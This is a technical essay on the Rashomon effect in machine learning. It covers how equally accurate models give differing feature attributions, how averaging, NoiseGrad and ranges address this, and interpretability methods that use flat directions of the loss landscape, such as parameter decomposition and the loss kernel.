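The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write it as

$$\mathcal R_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)\le L^*+\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in that class and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

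When the architecture is fixed and performance is measured by training loss, this set corresponds to a region of low loss in parameter space. The region includes any ridge of best solutions and a margin around it, which extends about $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. In the linear model with a duplicated input, a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.01$ allows a step of 0.1 along the steepest direction, where $\lambda=2$, and a step of any length along the flat direction.

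A ridge is connected, but the Rashomon set can include separate regions of parameter space and even other kinds of model. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) gives an example in which a linear classifier, a decision tree and a clustering method all separate circles from triangles. Moving along a ridge changes only a network's weights, so it cannot turn the network into a decision tree. A long ridge may also contribute only one function to the set, as each branch of the hyperbola $vw=1$ does.

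Researchers usually choose the members of the set by accuracy on held-out data, and models with the same training loss can differ in that accuracy. The four linear models with a duplicated input would all stay in the set if $c$ still copied $a$ in the held-out data, but most would be excluded if $a$ and $c$ varied separately.

Nobody can list all the equally accurate networks. Researchers instead train many networks and keep the accurate ones, so they see only those that their training procedure tends to reach.

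### Measuring agreement

A common measure of agreement is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two attribution lists have in common. For example, it can be used to compare two lending models' attribution scores for the same applicant's five inputs.

| Input feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Savings | 0.10 | 0.45 |
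| Age | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Years at address | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The top two features are income and debt for A, and savings and debt for B, so the overlap is $1/2$. The overlap for the top three is $3/3$, although the two models rank those three in opposite orders. If two rankings of $d$ features are unrelated, their top $k$ features overlap by $k/d$ on average, which is 0.4 for the top two and 0.6 for the top three. An overlap means little without this baseline.

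Kendall's $W$ compares whole rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals 0.75 for these two lists, while pairs of unrelated rankings average 0.5. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used $W$ and a top-$k$ measure to compare boosted decision trees and graph neural networks that predict a car's actions from traffic scenes. It found significant disagreement among models of similar accuracy.

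### Which randomness changes the explanation

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) was an early large comparison of networks that differed only in their starting weights. Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular data sets and 20 on news articles, and kept those within 5 per cent of the best accuracy. These networks produced nearly identical output probabilities, but their attributions varied widely under most combinations of method and measure.

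Some explanation methods use random sampling, so their explanations could disagree even for a single network. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, fit a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered inputs. KernelSHAP does this to estimate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Müller and colleagues therefore increased the number of samples until repeated explanations of the same network were stable. The software's default number of samples was too low for many of the networks.

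Apicella and colleagues extended the comparison to three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For each source they trained 100 networks while holding the other two fixed, and they trained another 100 with all three varying. They repeated this for several batch sizes, using fully connected networks on three tabular data sets and a ResNet-20 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

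They explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input. They then computed the overlap of the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features, using only cases where both networks predicted the same class.

On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap. Varying everything at once gave similar results, while example order and dropout had less effect. One possible reason is that, in the linear model with a duplicated input, the starting weights alone determine how credit is divided between the two copies, whatever the order of the examples.

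On images, the three sources differed much less. Apicella and colleagues cannot tell whether the data or the architecture is responsible, because they used different networks for tables and images. They suggest that chance agreement may be more likely for images, since the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 input contains about 307 values. But the top 10 per cent of two unrelated rankings overlap by 10 per cent on average, however many features there are, so chance agreement does not explain the difference by itself.

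The networks in these comparisons always chose the same class, but their explanations did not always agree. On images, the overlap in explanations stayed almost constant for accuracy tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so a stricter accuracy requirement did not help much either.

The number of good networks also poorly predicted how much they differed. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights often left the fewest networks within the tolerance, yet those networks disagreed most in their predictions. Apicella and colleagues measured this disagreement by ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the set predict different classes. Adding networks to a set never lowers its ambiguity, so the higher ambiguity of the smaller sets is strong evidence that their networks were more varied. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50 per cent, although a typical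 pair of networks would disagree on far fewer images.

### Initialisation noise in saliency maps

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, a 2023 conference paper, measured how much of an image's attribution map is specific to one training run. They computed the map for 30 separately trained networks and found the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

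$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than the pattern they share. The table gives the average ratio for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
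| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

The Imagenette networks all had validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, but the noise in their gradients was about 70 per cent larger than the signal. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, makes maps look cleaner but removed little of this variation. Only Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps, had more signal than noise.

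SHAP had the lowest ratio, but that does not necessarily make it a bad method. Woerl and colleagues point out that a method that closely tracks what each network uses should give different results for networks that use different things. Müller and colleagues had instead recommended KernelSHAP and LIME as the methods most likely to stay consistent across models. The two studies used different kinds of data and different measures, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general.

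Starting weights caused only part of the noise. When Woerl and colleagues fixed them and varied only the rest of the training, the gradient ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, which means about 16 per cent less noise if the shared pattern stayed equally strong. This modest change is consistent with the small differences between sources that Apicella and colleagues found on images. In simpler networks trained on FashionMNIST, extra width reduced the noise, while extra depth and nonlinear operations increased it.

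Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. The ratio therefore improves about 5.5-fold with 30 networks and 7-fold with 50. For the Imagenette gradient, it would rise from 0.59 to about 3.2 and 4.2, respectively.

Woerl and colleagues conclude that averaging 30 networks brings the ratio well above 1 for every method, but their smallest ratios are probably too high. Even maps of pure noise would have a ratio of about 0.18, because the average of 30 such maps is not exactly zero. The lowest ratio they report is 0.25, for SHAP on a VGG-19 network. Correcting for this noise lowers it to about 0.17, and averaging 30 networks would then raise it to about 0.95 instead of 1.4.

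### Averaging over retrained networks

Separately trained networks can differ along data-dependent flat directions, lie in separate regions of low loss, and retain small differences along steep directions. Averaging attributions over these networks covers all three kinds of difference, to the extent that training produces them. Differences due to parameter symmetries do not affect gradient attributions, so the networks' neurons do not need to be matched first.

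The average gradient is the exact gradient of the ensemble, the model that outputs the mean of the networks' outputs. It therefore describes the deployed model if that model is the ensemble, but usually not if it is a single member. For example, the linear models $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$ have an average gradient of $(1,1,1)$, which gives the third input, $c$, a score of 1 even though the first model ignores it.

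Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when good models order features differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model's own order, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it never reports a tie. They checked the proof by computer. Suppose one good model ranks $a$ above $c$ and another ranks $c$ above $a$. A stable and complete ranking must order $a$ and $c$ the same way for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

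Their solution is to average importance scores over retrained models and report a tie when the data do not favour either feature. To tell two features apart, they estimate that one needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. If $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, this gives 25 models. With normally distributed differences, the average would still put the features in the wrong order about 5 per cent of the time. For exact copies treated equally by training, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough, so a tie is the right answer.

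The method averages absolute SHAP values, so its result may not describe the ensemble either. For example, the linear models $(5,1,-3)$ and $(-3,1,5)$ have an average absolute weight of 4 on both $a$ and $c$, but their ensemble has a weight of 1 on each. Both models do depend heavily on these inputs, but most of that dependence cancels when their outputs are averaged.

An average can also hide disagreement between models, since an average score of 1 could come from scores that are all 1 or from scores split evenly between 0 and 2. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation with the average, or reporting how often each feature appears in the top $k$.

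### NoiseGrad

Training dozens of networks is expensive. NoiseGrad, which Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, introduced, perturbs the weights of one trained network instead:

1. Multiply every weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the attribution for the chosen input using the perturbed network.
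3. Repeat with new random numbers and average the attributions. Bykov and colleagues found ten repetitions sufficient.

The NoiseGrad paper recommends a noise level that lowers accuracy by about 5 per cent of the gap between the original accuracy and chance. For a ten-class network with 90 per cent accuracy, chance is 10 per cent, so the target is 86 per cent. FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad, using half the usual noise level for each.

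The main test used handwritten digits placed on randomly chosen photographs. The background carried no information about the digit, so a good attribution should highlight the digit. The table shows averages over 256 images for a ResNet-9. Faithfulness measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of altering pixels, and sensitivity measures how much the attribution map changes when the input changes slightly.

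| Method | Localisation, higher is better | Faithfulness, higher is better | Sensitivity, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

NoiseGrad clearly made the maps more stable under small input changes and placed more of the attribution on the digit than plain gradients did. Its advantage over SmoothGrad in localisation was small. The gain in faithfulness was small compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.15).

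NoiseGrad perturbs the weights in steep directions as well as flat ones. In a large network, most of a random step lies along nearly flat directions because there are so many of them, but the intended loss of accuracy has to come from the steeper ones. Bykov and colleagues want the perturbations to bring decision boundaries close to the input, because they expect gradients to be more informative near a boundary. In the small classifiers that Sabanayagam and colleagues studied, the steepest directions were the ones that moved the boundary.

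The method multiplies the weights by random numbers rather than adding noise to them. Rescaling ReLU neurons therefore does not affect the method, because the same multipliers produce the same function before and after rescaling.

But multiplication also prevents NoiseGrad from finding some alternatives. In the linear model $(2,1,0)$, the weight on $c$ is zero, and multiplying it by noise leaves it at zero. NoiseGrad therefore never reaches $(0,1,2)$, and its average gradient remains $(2,1,0)$. This average describes the deployed model well but represents the Rashomon set poorly. In a nonlinear network, the noise switches some neurons on or off, so the average can differ from the original attribution. It then describes a group of slightly less accurate networks centred on the deployed one.

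### Reporting a range

Reporting a range of importance values avoids having to choose one average. Li and colleagues report a feature's smallest and largest importance among sampled members of the Rashomon set. They measure importance by how much the loss rises when the feature's values are perturbed or shuffled between examples.

The search avoids retraining by keeping a reference model fixed and transforming its inputs. It changes one feature at a time and stops when the loss exceeds the tolerance. In a neural network, rescaling a feature is equivalent to rescaling the first-layer weights applied to it. The transformation also works for a model whose internal parameters are hidden, such as a decision tree trained by someone else.

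The method can miss much of the real range. Suppose the reference model is $(2,1,0)$ and the tolerance is 0.005. Rescaling $a$ alone can move its weight only between 1.9 and 2.1, and rescaling $c$ does nothing because its weight is zero. But the weight on $a$ can take any value along the ridge if the weight on $c$ compensates. A search over single features misses these solutions because reaching them requires changing both weights together, along a flat direction that depends on the data.

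Retraining can also give too narrow a range. If the starting weights on $a$ and $c$ differ by at most 0.2, gradient descent preserves that difference, and the final weight on $a$ always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The width of this range depends on the choice of starting weights, not on how firmly the data determine the feature's importance. In both cases, the true range is at least as wide as the reported one.

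A range describes the set of models, but it can be reported with the deployed model's own score. For example, a score of 2 in a range from 0 to 2 means that the deployed model relies on the feature but another good model does not.

### One arbitrary model, or the one in use

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of explaining a model only after training. They write that even a faithful explanation of that kind describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". Another training run could have produced an equally good model with a different explanation.

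One proposal is to fix the form of the explanation before training. The language model Steerling-8B passes its predictions through a library of human-readable concepts, with a separate term for whatever those concepts do not cover. It also trains on text with hidden tokens, so removing a token to test its importance produces a kind of input the model has seen in training. Every training run then shares the same concepts and the same definition of a removed token.

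Explanations with the same form can still assign different scores. The linear models $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,2)$ both split their output exactly into contributions from the same three named inputs, but the scores for $a$ and $c$ differ. Using a fixed set of concepts makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but whether they agree still has to be measured.

The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the deployed model is the one that needs explaining, and that the explanation of its decision is not arbitrary even if the choice of model is. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's income, knowing that another model would have used their debts does not help the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each individual model.

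This reply is sound for questions about a particular decision or a fault in a particular system, but it does not cover the use of attributions to learn about the world. Woerl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts a patient's prognosis from tissue images. For a doctor who wants to know which features of the tissue matter, an average of the attributions from many networks is more useful than those from one. Even that average depends on the chosen architecture and training method, and the features it highlights help the networks predict the prognosis but do not necessarily cause the disease.

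The distinction also matters when a company updates its model. Müller and colleagues warn that the company cannot reuse explanations stored for the old model, even if the new model is equally accurate. A customer may receive the same decision from both models for different reasons, and each explanation can be correct for its own model.

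## Interpretability methods built on flat directions

Chance partly determines where a network ends up along a ridge, so some details of its weights don't affect its training predictions. Several interpretability methods build on the idea that if flat directions show which details are irrelevant, they may also help identify the network's internal features. Much of this work starts from singular learning theory, which measures flatness by volume instead of curvature.

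### Flatness as volume

Take all the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above it, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be their volume. For small $\varepsilon$ the volume usually follows a power law,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{q},$$

although some minima need an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $q$ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a local version for the neighbourhood of a single minimum. A lower coefficient means a flatter minimum, because the region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. It is also roughly the number of extra binary digits needed to specify the region when $\varepsilon$ halves.

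Exactly flat directions dominate this volume. The region's width shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ along a direction with positive curvature, which adds one half to the exponent of $\varepsilon$, but stays constant along an exactly flat direction, which adds nothing. For example, take the losses $w_1^2$ and $w_1^2+0.0001\,w_2^2$, with both parameters between −1 and 1. At $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the two regions have similar areas, 0.04 and 0.031. At $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the areas are 0.0004 and 0.0000031, so the tiny curvature along $w_2$ makes the second region 127 times smaller than the first.

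If $p_{\text{free}}$ of the $p$ parameters can vary freely and the loss rises quadratically in all other directions, the learning coefficient is $(p-p_{\text{free}})/2$. This count fails when flat directions cannot be combined. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, either parameter can vary while the other is zero, but the loss rises if both are nonzero. Counting both parameters as free would give a coefficient of 0, but the correct value is $\tfrac12$.

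*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden values and then tries to reconstruct them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. One solution represents five of the inputs and ignores the sixth, while another represents all six. The second has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 against 7). The difference of 1.5 comes from three parameters, two weights and a bias, that are free in the first solution and fixed in the second.

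For large networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They take many small training steps from the trained weights $w^*$, adding random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$ at each step. The estimate is the average rise in loss from $w^*$ to the sampled weights, multiplied by $n/\log n$ for $n$ training examples. They applied this method to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, image classifiers and language models. In a ResNet-18, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy. As in the older experiments on batch size, this does not show that the lower coefficient caused the higher accuracy.

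Rescaling ReLU neurons leaves the true coefficient unchanged, so it avoids the main objection to the trace and the largest eigenvalue. The estimate isn't guaranteed to stay the same, because the pull towards $w^*$ depends on the Euclidean distance between weights, which rescaling can change.

### Three sources of flatness

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted the coefficient to study a network's internals. They replaced the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. A change that helps some examples and harms others can leave the training loss constant, but it raises the behavioural loss. They also kept $\varepsilon$ above zero, because a trained network contains noise that is not worth explaining, though how to choose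 $\varepsilon$ remains an open problem. They call twice the resulting coefficient the effective parameter count.

They then looked for structures inside a network that lower this count. Let $h_j$ be the value of neuron $j$ in one layer and $g_i$ the derivative of the output with respect to the total input of neuron $i$ in the next. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight between them is $g_ih_j$, the same product the K-FAC edit uses. If some combination of the $h_j$ is zero on every training example, the weights into each neuron of the next layer have a flat direction.

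Suppose that a layer has three neurons with $h_3=h_1+h_2$ on all the training data, and that two neurons in the next layer read them with weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding any multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ to either row changes nothing on the training data, so there are two flat directions. One can use them to disconnect the third neuron altogether, by adding its weight in each row to the other two:

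$$\widetilde W=\begin{pmatrix}4&5&0\\3&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With hidden values $(1,2,3)$, both matrices give 14 and 1. But if a new input produced $(1,2,0)$, the original matrix would give 5 and 4, while the simplified one would still give 14 and 1. The flat directions depend on the data, as they do in the linear model with a duplicated input. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay pushes a network to ignore combinations that never vary in training. But that argument favours one particular setting of the weights, which is different from the simplified matrix.

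Dependent gradients, like dependent activations, create weight directions with zero curvature. If the output's gradient is always zero along some combination of the next layer's inputs, each neuron in the earlier layer has such a direction. The loss can still rise along these directions because of higher derivatives.

The remaining source is ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same training examples. If A and B are two such neurons, adding half of A's incoming weights to B's adds half of A's value to B's, and subtracting half of B's outgoing weights from A's cancels the effect. A group of $s$ such neurons gives up to $s^2$ free directions, of which $s$ are the usual rescalings. This cancellation too can fail on new inputs, where one neuron may be on and the other off.

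### The Interaction Basis

The simplified matrix $\widetilde W$ depends on an arbitrary choice, since one could have disconnected the first neuron instead. The Interaction Basis avoids the choice by describing each layer with new coordinates:

1. Find the principal components of the layer's values, which are uncorrelated combinations ordered by how much they vary over the data. Drop those that never vary and rescale the rest to equal size.
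2. In these coordinates, average the products of the output's derivatives, much as the Hessian does for parameters. Use the eigenvectors of this table as the final coordinates and drop those with eigenvalue zero.

In the example, the first step drops the combination $h_1+h_2-h_3$. If the network's output depended only on the first neuron of the next layer, the second step would leave a single feature, proportional to $4h_1+5h_2$. The features stay the same up to sign if a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next layer undoes the multiplication, unless two eigenvalues are equal. The method removes the flat directions that come from dependent activations and dependent gradients, but not those from neurons that fire together. Its derivation treats activations and gradients as independent of each other, as K-FAC does.

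In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that needs less computation, using derivatives of the next chosen layer instead of the final output. They used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer, and removed the weakest connections. They used ordinary principal components as the baseline.

The results on toy models were moderately good. In five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, about 14 of the middle-layer principal components were irrelevant to the output, compared with three features in the new basis. Features in the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. They were also no closer to each representing a single frequency of the trigonometric method such models use.

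In small CIFAR-10 classifiers, the new basis needed fewer connections at every layer and isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this direction scored 0.932 as an animal detector, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. When the researchers set it to the average value for the correct group, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This shows that later layers use the direction as expected, although some improvement is unsurprising because the intervention supplies part of the right answer.

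On language models the method mostly failed. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, as did some of the principal components. A random sample of the other directions was hard to interpret. In both the new basis and the principal component basis, one could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. In the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the new basis had consistently sparser connections, but its features were not clearer.

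Apollo Research, where the team did this work, described the outcome as mostly negative. Its best guess was that language models have more features than dimensions, with only a few active at once. A basis cannot have more directions than the layer has neurons, so it cannot give each of these features its own direction.

### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Parameter space has far more dimensions than any layer, which leaves room for more features. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore split the weights. They give the example of a language model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Changing the weights that store this fact changes the output on inputs where the model uses it. On all other inputs, deleting those weights would have no effect, so the direction they form is flat there.

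Flat directions are easy to find for a single example and a single output, because every direction orthogonal to the gradient $g_i$ has zero curvature, so all but one dimension is flat. It is harder to find a set of directions that together account for the whole network when only a few are needed for each input.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) writes the trained parameters $\theta^*$ as a sum of components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as long as $\theta^*$ itself, and trains the components with three losses:

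- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss compares the original output on an input with the output of a network built from only the $k$ most important components for that input.
- The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of the matrices in the active components, which favours components that span few layers and have low rank.

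Attribution decides which components count as important. For one output, the score of component $c$ on input $x$ is the size of

$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot P_c,$$

which is gradient times input with weights in place of inputs. Take the function $f=2x_1+3x_2$, where only one of the inputs is non-zero in any example. The components $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$ add up to the weights. On the input $(1,0)$ their scores are 2 and 0, so the first component alone reproduces the output. A single component $(2,3)$ would satisfy the first two losses equally well, but it has a singular value of 3.6, whereas the separate components have 2 and 3. The simplicity loss therefore favours the split.

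Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models whose correct decomposition they knew. In the superposition model, it recovered one component for each input feature. In a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, it found one component for each function, and it did the same in a third model that spreads the functions over several layers. The components matched the correct ones with a small error, but APD found them only for a narrow range of settings.

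### From toy models to a language model

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess $k$ in advance, and gradient attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and judges their importance by removing them instead of by attribution. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero. If $g$ is zero, the output should therefore stay constant however much of the subcomponent is removed. Unlike the Hessian, this tests flatness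 over a finite distance. SPD solved all of APD's toy problems and two harder ones.

Random scaling also tests combinations of subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both should count as important.

However, random draws rarely hit the most damaging combination, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) added a search for it. The method, VPD, has five loss terms. Two penalise changes in the output when subcomponents are scaled, one for random scaling and one for deliberately harmful scaling. A third penalises importance, and a fourth penalises subcomponents that many inputs use, because one subcomponent can otherwise serve two unrelated purposes. The last keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

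They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, which was all of them except those that convert tokens to and from vectors. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. For instance, a pair in an attention layer together detected the word "it" followed by certain forms of "to be". They also edited the model's predictions about emotions by changing subcomponents by hand.

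The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss per token | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
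| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts that VPD labels as necessary therefore leave out a substantial amount of what the model learned late in training, and the parts it labels as unnecessary cannot all be removed safely. The divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition is not robust to the 160-step search.

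VPD reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders, a standard method that replaces each MLP with a sparse approximation. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although VPD was less prone to overfitting its own objective.

### Directions that affect few examples

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), looks for such directions without splitting the weights. Its premise is that a network with many flat directions over the whole data set should have even more for any subset of it. The method, L3D, works with gradients instead of parameter values:

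1. Pair each example with another one at random, and measure how far apart the network's two outputs are.
2. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the parameters, treating the second output as fixed.
3. Convert the gradient into one coefficient for each of a set of candidate directions, and keep only the largest coefficients, usually a tenth of them across the batch.
4. Rebuild the gradient from the directions that remain, and adjust the candidates to reduce the error.

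The second output is necessary because the distance between an output and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. If a direction does not affect an example's output to first order, it does not contribute to that example's gradient. With a good set of directions, each example's gradient therefore involves only a few of them.

On a superposition model with five inputs and two hidden values, L3D found one direction for each input. The rebuilt gradients were off by 19 per cent of their length. In a network trained to compute fixed linear combinations of ten inputs, the error was 6.4 per cent, and the directions closely matched the true coefficients. In a deeper network that squared each of its five inputs, the error was 32 per cent. Much of that error probably came from keeping only a tenth of the coefficients, which with five directions leaves an average of half a direction per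 example.

Moving the weights along one of these directions mainly changed the output for the matching input, even in the deeper network. Outputs for other inputs began to change only after large moves. This result is stronger evidence than the reconstruction error for the claim that the directions are nearly flat for most examples, because it comes from changing the network's weights.

Chrisman and colleagues also tried the method on single blocks of two larger networks, using 100 directions for each block. In an attention block of TinyStories-8M, a language model trained on children's stories, the error was 40 per cent. One direction mostly affected the word after "Thank", and another the word after "Once upon". Chrisman and colleagues judged most of the 100 directions interpretable, but did not score them systematically. In a block of the image classifier MobileNetV3-small, the error was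 lower, at 23 per cent, but 40 per cent of the directions were never used and many of the rest were harder to interpret.

### Comparing inputs across the low-loss region

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues does not choose any directions. It samples many slightly different networks around the trained weights $w^*$ and asks which inputs become harder or easier together. The samples come from the distribution

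$$p(w)\propto e^{-\beta L_n(w)}\,e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss summed over the training examples. The first factor favours low loss and the second keeps the samples near $w^*$. The kernel for two inputs $z$ and $z'$ is the covariance of their losses over these samples,

$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\ell(z';w)\big],$$

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation.

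Suppose a model fits exactly and the weights on two of its inputs vary independently by $u$ and $v$, with equal variance. An example that uses only the first input has loss $\tfrac12u^2$, and one that uses only the second has loss $\tfrac12v^2$, so these losses are uncorrelated. An example that uses both inputs has loss $\tfrac12(u+v)^2$, which has correlation one half with each of the other losses. More generally, Adam and colleagues prove that two tasks have zero covariance if they depend on separate sets of weights.

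The samples spread furthest along flat directions, where only the pull towards $w^*$ limits them. Parameter symmetries add nothing to the covariances because they leave the loss on every input unchanged. But data-dependent flat directions can make losses on new inputs vary together, and the kernel can be computed on those inputs too.

To test the method, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. The kernel separated 10,000 sums and divisions into two clusters, plus a small one for divisions with a numerator of zero, and covariances between the tasks were close to zero. The tasks used separate sets of input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms, which makes this a fairly easy test. The researchers did not establish that the mechanisms were separate.

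They then computed the kernel for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier Inception-v1. Highly correlated images often shared a texture, shape, colour or type of object. On a map of the correlations, animals were separate from most objects, and dogs, birds and musical instruments formed their own regions, broadly matching ImageNet's label hierarchy. The computation took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The result depends on how strongly $\gamma$ holds the samples near $w^*$, and a correlation between two images does not identify which internal feature they share.

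Sampling from the low-loss region seems to matter. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a related covariance to measure how 32 components of a language model relate to individual tokens. Replacing the low-loss samples with random noise of equal size in every direction made the results for different components almost the same. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the same type of sampling to networks trained on physical data.

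### Discarding, sorting and averaging

The methods treat flat directions differently, and none has yet produced a complete account of a large network.

| Method | Treatment of flat directions | Largest test described |
|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | Discards them | GPT2-small, with little gain over principal components |
| VPD, the successor of APD and SPD | Sorts them by the inputs that need them | Nearly all the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model |
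| L3D | Sorts them by the examples they affect | One block of a language model and one of an image classifier |
| Loss kernel | Averages over them | Inception-v1 on 10,000 photographs |

The treatment matters for the parameter $c$ from the opening section, which is used for a word found in only one of a million training examples. The Local Interaction Basis would probably drop its input, since that input hardly varies over the data. Dropping it would not harm the average loss but would remove the feature that decides the prediction for that word, much as the K-FAC edit removes rare facts.

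VPD could in principle give $c$ its own subcomponent, needed on only one example. But Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, and this one's average would be exactly one in a million. L3D is unlikely to use one of its 100 directions for $c$, because ignoring a single example barely changes its average error.

The word would show up most clearly in the loss kernel. Few examples constrain $c$, so it varies widely among the sampled networks, and the loss on that one example varies with it. But if no other input uses $c$, this variation will not correlate with the loss on anything else, so the kernel would show that the example is unusual but not why.
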